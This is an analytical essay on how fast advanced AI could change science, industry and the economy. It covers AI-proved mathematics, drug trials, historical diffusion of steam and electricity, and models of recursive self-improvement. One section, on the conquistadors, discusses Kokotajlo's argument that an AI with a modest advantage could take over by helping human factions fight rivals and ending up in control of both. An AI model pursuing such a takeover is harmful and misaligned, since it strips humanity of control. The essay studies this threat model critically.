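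Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply a similar idea to the whole economy. They divide work by whether someone or something has to be physically present. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, even though both take a lot of thought. AI could write better lessons, but they argue that pupils would still need teachers and classrooms. They point out that American school districts that taught online during the pandemic got significantly worse results.

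If physical work and intelligence complement each other in this way, the benefit of adding more AI eventually levels off, however fast AI improves. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. If intelligence can instead replace physical work, output can keep growing. In their main scenario, they assume the two are complements and base the strength of the effect on how easily manufacturers replace workers with machines. That is a reasonable stand-in, but it doesn't measure how well intelligence can replace physical work.

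Their other evidence, that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, covers only the narrow range of human intelligence. The levelling off also depends on the amount of physical equipment and labour staying fixed. An AI that helped people build more factories would raise the limit.

### Mathematics, where thinking is most of the work

Both models imply that AI should speed up mathematics far more than medicine, because mathematicians rarely need a laboratory. A test came in late 2026, when AI systems tackled problems that included three of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of these since 2000, and mathematicians had previously solved only one.

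The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can ever produce an infinite speed. The Riemann hypothesis concerns how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. The Yang–Mills problem is whether a theory behind much of particle physics is mathematically sound, and whether it predicts a "mass gap", meaning it allows no massless particles. Two Hindustan Times articles, *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* and *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, describe most of the claims below.

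| Claim | Announced in 2026 | Status in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes: infinite speed is possible if an outside force acts on the fluid (OpenAI) | 8 September | Computer-checked, and mathematicians think it correct, but the code and the written paper don't match |
| Kakeya conjecture, about turning a needle in the smallest space, proved in every dimension (OpenAI) | 26 October | Proof released for experts to study |
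| Exponential Time Hypothesis, a supposed limit on the speed of algorithms, disproved (OpenAI) | 26 October | Proof released for experts to study |
| Yang–Mills theory is mathematically sound (OpenAI) | 26 October | Five outside physicists accepted it on 10 November; written proof unreleased and mass gap unsolved |
| Riemann hypothesis proved (Levent Alpöge with Anthropic's Claude) | 20 November | Lean experts certified it on 21 November; no person has read the whole proof |
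| Navier–Stokes: infinite speed is possible with no outside force (Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge) | 20 November | Nobody can fully check it until they release a missing data file |

Much of the checking relied on Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code. Within a day, dozens of people had run the code successfully, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the Riemann hypothesis rather than an easier one. Several separately written programs then accepted the proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This is very strong evidence that the hypothesis is true. The Clay Institute will still wait until a solution has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it.

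Lean can't confirm that a paper makes the same argument as the code it checks. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's first Navier–Stokes paper makes a different argument from the code. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI suggested its models may have found two different proofs.

The first Navier–Stokes proof shows how quickly research can go when nobody has to wait for an experiment. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that, according to OpenAI, about 10,000 AI agents working at once reached a proof after 88 hours. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. The problem was about 90 years old, but human mathematicians were already close to a solution.

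The Yang–Mills result supports Yudkowsky's view that a shortage of thinking often holds science back. The AI's proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says that ten researchers like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. But he guesses that a solution to the mass gap is "pretty far off", because there is no comparable work to build on.

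People may still learn very little from a correct proof. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says it has been very difficult to get any human understanding out of OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper. Alpöge chose the approach for the Riemann proof, but he writes that Claude then "far outpaced me" (Hindustan Times, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*). He admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

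Researchers had hoped that a solution to Navier–Stokes would give them new ways to analyse turbulence and the lift on an aircraft's wings. For some problems, AI can now do nearly all the work of producing a certified theorem. But to get a better wing, someone still has to extract a useful method from the proof, design the wing and test it. AI might learn to explain its proofs well, which would speed up extracting the method more than testing the wing.

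### Biology, where experiments take most of the time

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the best example of computing that replaced laboratory work in biology. Measuring the shape of one protein can take months or years. By 2022, AlphaFold's developers had published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as experimenters had measured in fifty years. But the developers trained AlphaFold on well over 100,000 of those measured shapes, so the experiments had to come first.

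Jones cites AlphaFold as an example of a huge improvement in a narrow task that does little by itself to speed up drug development. A company still has to find out which protein to target, whether a molecule that affects it is safe, and whether patients get better.

AI-designed drugs have reached that last stage, with modest results so far. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target and design a drug, rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial published in Nature Medicine in 2025, 71 patients in China took one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. Those who took the largest single daily dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air on average than at the start, while those on the placebo lost about 20 millilitres. Each group had fewer than 20 people and the main aim was to test safety, so larger trials are needed to find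 out whether the drug works.

The company says it took about 18 months to go from searching for a target to having a candidate drug. Trials in people were under way by early 2022, but more than three years later the drug had still not been through a large trial. AI had shortened the design stage, but trials took up most of the total time.

A 2024 review by Jayatunga and colleagues in Drug Discovery Today found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered drugs passed the first stage of human trials, which mainly tests safety. Human-designed drugs pass that stage less often. Only about 40 per cent passed the second stage, which starts to test whether a drug works, and that was no better than usual. The second figure is based on very few drugs, and newer AI systems may do better, but the results suggest that designing a safe molecule was easier than predicting which molecule would help a patient.

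#### Novices in a laboratory

AI might also help by telling people how to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they worked alone on tasks that model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but were given no protocols. Half could use the internet without AI, and the other half could also use the leading language models of the time.

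Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). AI seemed to help more with some of the steps. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, though this difference could be due to chance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers later combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have had no effect or even made success less likely.

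The study is good evidence that a model can score well on a biology test without being able to make a beginner competent in the laboratory. It's less useful for deciding how much of the beginners' difficulty was physical, because the models often gave them the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and a more intelligent model would make fewer of these mistakes. Participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a movement than to follow a written description of it. Experienced scientists might have got more help from the models than beginners did. The models date from the summer of 2025, and no comparable trial with 2026 models has appeared.

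### What robots would change

A robot that could do the laboratory work itself wouldn't have to teach a beginner. It would move tasks from people to machines, which in Jones's model raises the maximum speedup much more than making AI better at the tasks it already does. If a technician uses a bench for 40 of the week's 168 hours, a robot that never stopped could also get about four times as much work out of it.

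Kording and Marinescu expect robots to improve much more slowly than AI, because someone has to build and maintain each robot's body. If they are right, laboratories will have plenty of ideas for experiments long before they have enough robots to run them.

Robots would still have to wait for biological processes, and Jones's model doesn't include tasks that stay slow however much a laboratory spends on them. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, and four of those years are spent waiting to see how patients do. If AI and robots did everything else instantly, development would still take four years, so it would be only 2.5 times as fast. Developing more drugs at the same time wouldn't shorten the wait for any one of them.

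## How fast earlier technologies and small advantages changed the world

Even a drug that passes its trials helps no patients until doctors prescribe it and someone pays for it. This last stage, diffusion, has been slow for most technologies. People who expect AI to change the world quickly can point to a few technologies that spread very fast, or argue that AI is unlike any earlier technology.

### The electric factory

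*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) made electricity the standard example of slow diffusion. Economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity, and David pointed out that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and it probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, but in 1899 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light.

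Factories were nearly as slow. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, give the later figures below.

| Year | Share of American factory machinery's power that came from electric motors |
|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5 per cent |
| 1919 | Just over 50 per cent |
| 1929 | Nearly 80 per cent |

The productivity gains came later still. For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1 per cent a year. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year, with gains in nearly every industry.

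The way steam-powered factories worked helps explain why the gains took so long. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. A steam engine or water wheel turned the shafts, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole overhead system turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

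At first, owners used electric motors to turn the same shafts. In 1895, a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, had motors in its basement beside the steam engines they replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill now got its power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor had not changed. Later, owners gave each group of machines a motor and a short shaft, and eventually they gave every machine its own motor. They could then finally arrange machines in the order the work required, and put up lighter, single-storey buildings because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts. Materials moved through these factories faster, and workers could alter one department without stopping the others.

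Ignorance explains only part of the delay, since some manufacturers were already designing plants around electricity by the late 1890s. David and Wright mostly blame the old factories, which still worked. An owner gains by replacing a factory only if

old running cost > new running cost + yearly cost of the new building

A superintelligent adviser in 1905 would have told many factory owners to wait before replacing their buildings. If an old factory costs $100,000 a year to run and a new one would cost $80,000, switching saves $20,000 a year. But if interest and wear on the new building come to $30,000 a year, the owner should keep the old one.

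Firms had less reason to delay switching to electric power once electricity got cheaper, mostly after 1914. By then utilities had built large power stations and linked them across whole regions, partly because political changes had freed them from regulation by individual towns. Then, during the investment boom of the 1920s, firms were building new factories anyway.

Electricity was one of several causes of the productivity surge, and David attributed roughly half of the acceleration to electric motors. Mass immigration from Europe had also ended, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. This gave employers more reason to save labour and keep experienced workers. Nobody can check his estimate factory by factory for the whole country because the original census returns no longer exist, according to *Gains from factory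 electrification* (2025).

### Steam and the shortening of delays

Steam power took even longer. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, reports that steam did not match water power in Britain until 1830. In 1870, mines and cotton mills still used almost half of all steam power. Crafts estimates that steam's main boost to productivity came about 80 years after Watt's engine, compared with about 40 years for electricity. The published version (Crafts, 2004) puts steam's peak effect about 100 years after Watt's engine.

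For much of that time the engines weren't good enough. A job that took 30 pounds of coal in the engines before Watt's took 12.5 pounds in his, 5 in the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century, and 2 in those of the early twentieth. High pressure required much better boilers, and physicists didn't explain why it saved so much fuel until about 1850. A more intelligent engineer could probably have shortened this delay more than the one in electrification, because more of it came from missing knowledge, though someone would still have had to learn to make boilers that didn't burst.

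People could build quickly even in the nineteenth century. Britain's first major railway line opened in 1830, and by the early 1850s the country had about 7,000 miles of track. By 1855, its railways were worth 30 per cent of a year's national output.

Crafts also estimates that steam, at its peak, added less to British productivity each year than computing and communications added to American productivity between 1974 and 1990, when economists complained that computers were doing nothing for productivity. His method leaves out indirect benefits of steam, such as factories moving closer together, and the comparison somewhat favors computers because of how American statisticians measure their prices. Even so, anyone who expects AI to have an effect "comparable to the industrial revolution" within a few years is expecting it to act much faster than steam did.

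Countries have been adopting new technologies sooner after their invention. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The average was around a century for steamships and motor ships, but less than 20 years for personal computers. The trend began long before computers, so it doesn't depend on anything special about digital technology.

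But an adoption lag measures how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, and most people there may not use it until much later. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that the gap between rich and poor countries had narrowed in how soon technologies arrived but widened in how intensively they were used. Shorter lags are therefore better evidence that AI will be available everywhere quickly than that it will change everyone's work quickly.

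### Whether exceptional minds drove invention

A very intelligent AI might affect the number of inventions more than how fast they spread. If exceptional minds drove past invention, more such minds should greatly speed it up.

In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both thought of natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that inventions become almost inevitable once a culture has the necessary parts; if so, the absence of any one genius would have changed little.

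Repeated discoveries don't prove much, however. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples at random. On average, about 264 apples are touched by two or more people, but about 368 aren't touched at all. So even if many discoveries are made more than once, many others could still be missed, and a better mind might find them.

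The sociologist Robert Merton studied 264 discoveries that more than one scientist had made independently. He found that the physicist Lord Kelvin had taken part in at least 32 of them, and that it took about 30 other scientists to make the same discoveries without him. On this view, a genius does the work of many ordinary scientists, but others would eventually have done most of that work. An AI equal to thousands of Kelvins could make many discoveries sooner, at least where progress doesn't have to wait for laboratory work.

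An idea can also come too early to be useful. In the first century AD, Hero of Alexandria described a hollow ball that spun as steam escaped from it. Nobody built a commercially useful steam engine until about 1,600 years later. Hero's device was too weak and wasteful to do much work. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 relied on something Hero didn't know, that air has weight and can push a piston, and it needed metalworkers who could make a large cylinder.

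The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks the industrial revolution happened because Europeans had built up this kind of "useful knowledge" and could pass it between scientists and craftsmen. A technique is hard to improve when people don't know why it works. Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer tested part of this idea in a 2015 paper on France. They used subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, an Enlightenment reference work, to measure how many people in each city were strongly interested in science and technology. Cities with more subscribers per person grew faster after industrialisation began, but not before. Ordinary literacy didn't predict faster growth.

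This is good evidence that a small, knowledgeable elite can matter more than the average person's education. It's weaker evidence about intelligence, because subscribers also had money and connections, and some ran businesses. They also didn't transform their cities within a few years.

Robert Allen, another economic historian, puts more weight on prices. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), he argues that Britain had expensive workers and cheap coal, so it paid to invent machines that used coal to replace labour. Newcomen's engine burned so much fuel that it made most sense at a coal mine. In France, where wages were lower, an equally clever inventor would have had less reason to invent such machines. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider dispute part of the evidence, having found that British women who spun thread by hand earned much less than Allen assumed.

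Allen and Mokyr can both be partly right, since prices affect which inventions are worth making and knowledge affects who can make them. If Allen is right, very cheap AI would give firms in rich countries a strong reason to redesign their work around it, as cheap coal did.

### The atomic bomb

Nuclear weapons are a strong example of a new scientific idea quickly producing enormous power. In December 1938, German chemists found evidence that uranium atoms could split, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945.

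Building the atomic bomb took much more than clever physicists. The American project cost about $2 billion and employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak. Only about 4 per cent of the money went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Most paid for vast plants that produced enriched uranium and plutonium. Germany also had excellent physicists, including Werner Heisenberg, but its government never made a comparable effort, and they never came close to building a bomb.

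The bomb also changed the world quickly because a government could use it without persuading millions of customers or retraining an industry. Nuclear power stations rely on the same physics, but they had to compete with coal and satisfy regulators, and they have never supplied more than about 18 per cent of the world's electricity. An AI that invented a weapon for a determined government might therefore change the world much sooner than one that invented a better power station.

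### Three conquests

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks people overestimate the advantage that a takeover requires. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, describes three small forces that gained vast power in the sixteenth century:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and captured the Aztec capital, a city of more than 200,000 people, two years later.
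- Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage at their first meeting.
- Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized many of the main ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal within about seven years.

None of these conquerors had overwhelming technology. Some of Albuquerque's enemies had more cannons than he did, and many of Cortés's men gave up their metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Kokotajlo thinks better strategy and diplomacy made up for this. He concludes that an AI might need only a moderate advantage over its opponents to take over, not molecular factories or superhuman charm.

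In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo explains how a small advantage could grow. A conqueror has to convince people to obey him, and each victory brings him allies for the next battle. If a force of 500 doubled after every victory, it would number 128,000 after eight. It would have about a 17 per cent chance of winning all eight battles if its chance of winning each one were 80 per cent, and about a 66 per cent chance if it were 95 per cent. A modest advantage in each battle can therefore make a large difference to the final result, and most conquerors without it would fail.

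The usual objection is that the Spanish conquests owed much to disease and local politics. Smallpox spread through Mexico during the war and killed the emperor who had driven the Spanish out of the capital. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous Inca emperor before Pizarro arrived, and two of his sons had fought a civil war over the throne. Local people also did most of the fighting. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allies, many of whom had hated Aztec rule for years.

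Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but he withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. He points out that Albuquerque benefited from neither plague nor civil war. He also includes the local allies in his argument, because an AI could help one group of people fight another by advising them, and end up in control of both.

His reply about allies is good, because an AI wouldn't have to defeat humanity if it could find enough people who wanted its help against their rivals. His reply about disease is weaker, because Albuquerque had more limited success than the other two. Albuquerque took ports rather than empires, and his failure to capture Aden in 1513 left the Red Sea route open to Portugal's competitors.

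Other expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the Spanish governor had sent to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Kokotajlo accepts that perhaps a dozen such expeditions failed, but replies that they found no other great empire to conquer.

The conquests don't show much about intelligence in particular. Kokotajlo himself attributes the Europeans' better judgement to experience, since they had already invaded the Canary Islands and parts of the African coast. An AI would have no experience of taking over the world, and he only suggests that greater intelligence might make up for that.

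The conquerors also gained power much faster than they changed how people lived, although Spain did not complete its control of the Inca lands until 1572. In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, a commenter says the Spanish at first worked through local rulers and kept the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. The exception was disease, which killed a large part of the population without anyone planning it. The conquests are therefore better evidence that an AI could seize power quickly than that it could quickly make everyone richer.

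### Whether AI breaks the pattern

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and his co-authors reject the comparison between AI and technologies that spread slowly. They think Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's main effects to take decades, pay too much attention to cautious institutions, because the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may spend months deciding whether to buy a tool that predicts sepsis, but its doctors can already ask a chatbot about a patient without the hospital's involvement.

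They also argue that adopting AI requires less reorganization than adopting electricity did. Because a chatbot is general and resembles a person in some ways, a lawyer can use it much as she would use a paralegal. They think AI companies, governments and armed forces matter far more than other users, so if those three adopt AI quickly, slow adoption elsewhere won't matter much. They concede that industry will be slower, especially where firms have to build robots and refit factories.

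Narayanan and Kapoor answer by distinguishing access from use. "Deployment is not diffusion," they write in their AI as Normal Technology newsletter. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day. OpenAI then made ChatGPT switch models automatically, and their use rose dramatically. The rise supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that products matter, but it also shows that a company can sometimes remove a barrier with one update.

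They also give little weight to ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, because it is often compared with social networks, which are of little use until your friends join, and because two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work. They think AI's spread feels unusually fast because people used to get access to a new technology gradually, as its price fell. Now everyone gets access at once and has to keep deciding whether to use it.

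The two sides disagree about how widely doctors use chatbots. Alexander and his co-authors cite a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. A doctor who once asked about a drug's side effects might count towards the first figure but not the second, and neither figure measures whether patients got better.

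Hours of use aren't a perfect measure either. Alexander and his co-authors point out that most people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session. One answer to a president could matter more than a million cover letters. But this supports their argument only if the answer changes the decision, and an official may just use AI to justify what he already wanted to do.

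Radiology suggests that an AI's ability to do a job's tasks is a poor guide to how soon it will replace the people who do them. In a talk based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan recalls that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and says the expected growth isn't due to anyone having found a task at which radiologists beat AI.

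#### A technology that does its own adapting

The best reason to doubt the historical comparison is that a sufficiently capable AI could do most of the work of adopting a new technology. When factories switched to electric motors, people had to work out the new layout, draw the plans and train the workers. Such an AI could design the layout and explain the new system to every employee at once. It might also have saved much of the time that engineers spent improving the steam engine.

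It could also change the calculation that kept old factories open. In the earlier example, the new building cost $30,000 a year, so the owner did better to keep the old factory. If AI and robots cut that to $15,000, the new factory would cost $95,000 a year in total, and the owner should replace the old one at once. If many firms faced similar costs, a modest fall in the price of building could lead many of them to rebuild at about the same time, after years in which little seemed to change. A new company could build even sooner, because it has no old factory it could keep using instead.

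But someone would still have to pour the concrete, extend the power grid and get permission for both. A country that copies known technology gives some idea of how long such work takes, because much of the inventing is already done. After its reforms began in 1978, China could buy foreign machines, study foreign factories and hire foreign engineers. According to official figures, its economy grew by about 10 per cent a year for three decades. Even at that extraordinary rate, an economy takes about seven years to double. China also had to train hundreds of millions of workers and save the money to equip them. AI could greatly shorten the training, and robots could do some of the building, but people would first have to manufacture the robots.

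## Whether self-improvement would remove the limits

Many people accept that experiments, factories and institutions slow change, but still expect AI to transform the world within a few years. They expect AI to take over the work of improving AI, and the far more capable systems that result to take over the slow work as well.

I. J. Good thought that machines able to design better machines would certainly cause an intelligence explosion, but whether they would depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one. The term "recursive self-improvement" doesn't settle this, because people use it differently. In a note for METR (2026), two researchers complain that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for research done without people.

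### Yudkowsky's three cases

Yudkowsky introduces the problem by comparing a self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If *k* is 0.5, 100 neutrons lead to 50, then 25, and the reaction dies out. If *k* is 1.1, 100 neutrons become about 11,700 after fifty rounds. For an AI, *k* would be how much further improvement it gets from reinvesting each improvement in itself.

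If *k* is well below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". In many computing problems, steady gains in performance take exponentially more computing power. Suppose an AI's improvement equals the base-10 logarithm of the work it puts in. A million units of work bring an improvement of 6, and reinvesting that as 6 more units of work raises the total improvement only to about 6.000003.

If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is "intelligence combustion". The world economy already contains many clever people who reinvest what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially without exploding. On this view, AI would gradually raise the growth rate as it took over more of the thinking. No single system would contribute more than a tiny fraction of the growth.

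If *k* is far above 1, the result is an "intelligence explosion", the case Yudkowsky defends. People have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computers to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its gains to add more and faster processors and improve its algorithms, so its growth might be nothing like ours.

Yudkowsky adds that he isn't arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent. The physicist Enrico Fermi could calculate which layer of uranium would make the first reactor self-sustaining, but nobody can do the equivalent calculation for AI.

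The speed of a reaction also depends on how long each round takes. In Fermi's reactor in December 1942, *k* reached 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The number grew that slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge after a delay, and the reaction couldn't sustain itself without them. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

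### Whether each doubling takes longer than the last

Researchers who study AI progress often use a different number, *r*, which they can at least try to measure. *r* is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research ever done on it doubles. Software that is twice as efficient does twice as much work on the same chips.

Suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed set of chips. Each doubling of software then doubles the amount of research the AI can do in a month. But the next doubling of software needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one did, so it takes

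2^(1/*r*) / 2

times as long. If *r* is 0.7, the next doubling needs 2.69 times as much research from a workforce twice as large, and takes about 1.35 times as long. If *r* is 1.4, it needs only 1.64 times as much research, and takes 0.82 times as long.

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. If the first doubling takes a year, all ten take more than 53 years when *r* is 0.7 and less than five when *r* is 1.4.

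In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) put *r* at about 1, the border between speeding up and slowing down, because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. They also cite estimates of software progress that range from 2.5 to 10 times a year, which would imply an *r* between about 0.8 and 2.1 given the same growth in research effort. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* presents a related model, but a commenter complains that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five employees of AI companies.

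Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* points out that automating research would speed up progress even if *r* were too low for an explosion, because companies would keep adding chips. In the simple model above, if the supply of chips grows as fast as human research effort used to, software progress eventually becomes 1/(1 − *r*) times as fast as before, or about 3.3 times for an *r* of 0.7.

With an *r* of 1.4, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in about five and a half years. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a similar case in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

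Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time for one round of improvement shrinks towards zero. If every round takes at least a month, five years contain at most 60 rounds, and 60 finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. But each improvement could be much bigger than the last, so growth could outpace any exponential without becoming infinite.

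Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out how fast such growth could be by comparing how much each gain boosts later research with how quickly research gets harder. The ratio of the two works much like *k*. If it is 2 and a new model takes six months to build, the extra progress can at most double every six months, however many AI researchers there are.

### When experiments run short

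AI researchers also have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs.

Suppose each research project alternates between thinking and experiments. Better software speeds up the thinking, but the experiments take just as long because the supply of chips is fixed. The table shows how many months each doubling of software would take if the first took a year.

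| Doubling | *r* = 0.7, thinking only | *r* = 1.4, thinking only | *r* = 1.4, experiments take half the time at first | *r* = 1.4, experiments take a tenth of the time at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 16 | 10 | 16 | 11 |
| 3 | 22 | 8 | 22 | 11 |
| 4 | 29 | 7 | 34 | 13 |
| 5 | 39 | 5 | 53 | 17 |

If experiments take up half the time at first, even an *r* of 1.4 doesn't make progress accelerate. If they take up a tenth, progress speeds up briefly and then slows down. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and expect AI research to have several. AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and the parts it improves least will then hold back the rest. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency can only get twice as fast.

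The table is too pessimistic if better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. When a model takes half as much computing power to train, the same chips can train twice as many. But experiments on small models may be a poor guide to large ones. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic improvements have helped very large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm is useless until there are enough chips to take advantage of it, so a company that stopped adding chips would eventually stop making progress. Cunningham and colleagues also report an inconclusive attempt to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power.

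### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion needs growth to keep accelerating until machines are far more intelligent than people. He expects growth to slow down because good ideas get harder to find, slow steps hold back the whole process, and computers run into physical limits. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess ratings.

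The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) calculated that each doubling of chip density had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That increase is about four doublings of research effort, while chip density doubled about 20 times over the same four decades, which implies an *r* of about 5. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find while *r* stays far above 1. However, chip makers also relied on increasingly expensive factories, which an AI working on a fixed set of chips wouldn't have.

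The point about linear gains depends on the scale used to measure them. For example, a linear rise in a player's chess rating is an exponential rise in their expected odds against a given opponent. Nobody knows which scale matters for AI research.

Thorstad has a stronger case about how long the growth would last, because each further doubling could hit a limit. But ten doublings would make software about a thousand times as efficient, and AI might not need many more doublings to have very large effects.

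### The evidence from 2026

AI companies report that AI does a rapidly growing share of their research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises a September 2026 paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others. The paper cites Anthropic's report that in August AI systems completed 26 per cent of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. It also cites OpenAI's report that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. Both claims are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

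Other self-reported figures are consistent with this. Cunningham and colleagues, citing Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, report that the amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

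All of these measure how much the companies use AI, and that use could grow a lot without making research much faster. Anthropic also reported in a system card, the safety report it publishes with a new model, that it found no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the effect on research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They estimate that doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. With an *r* of 1, the feedback sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, or increase it by about 15 per cent per point.

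Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. If AI had made no difference to their work at the start, their productivity rose by about 9 per cent per point. At 15 per cent per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, and they think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and the most recent points may have raised productivity more than the early ones.

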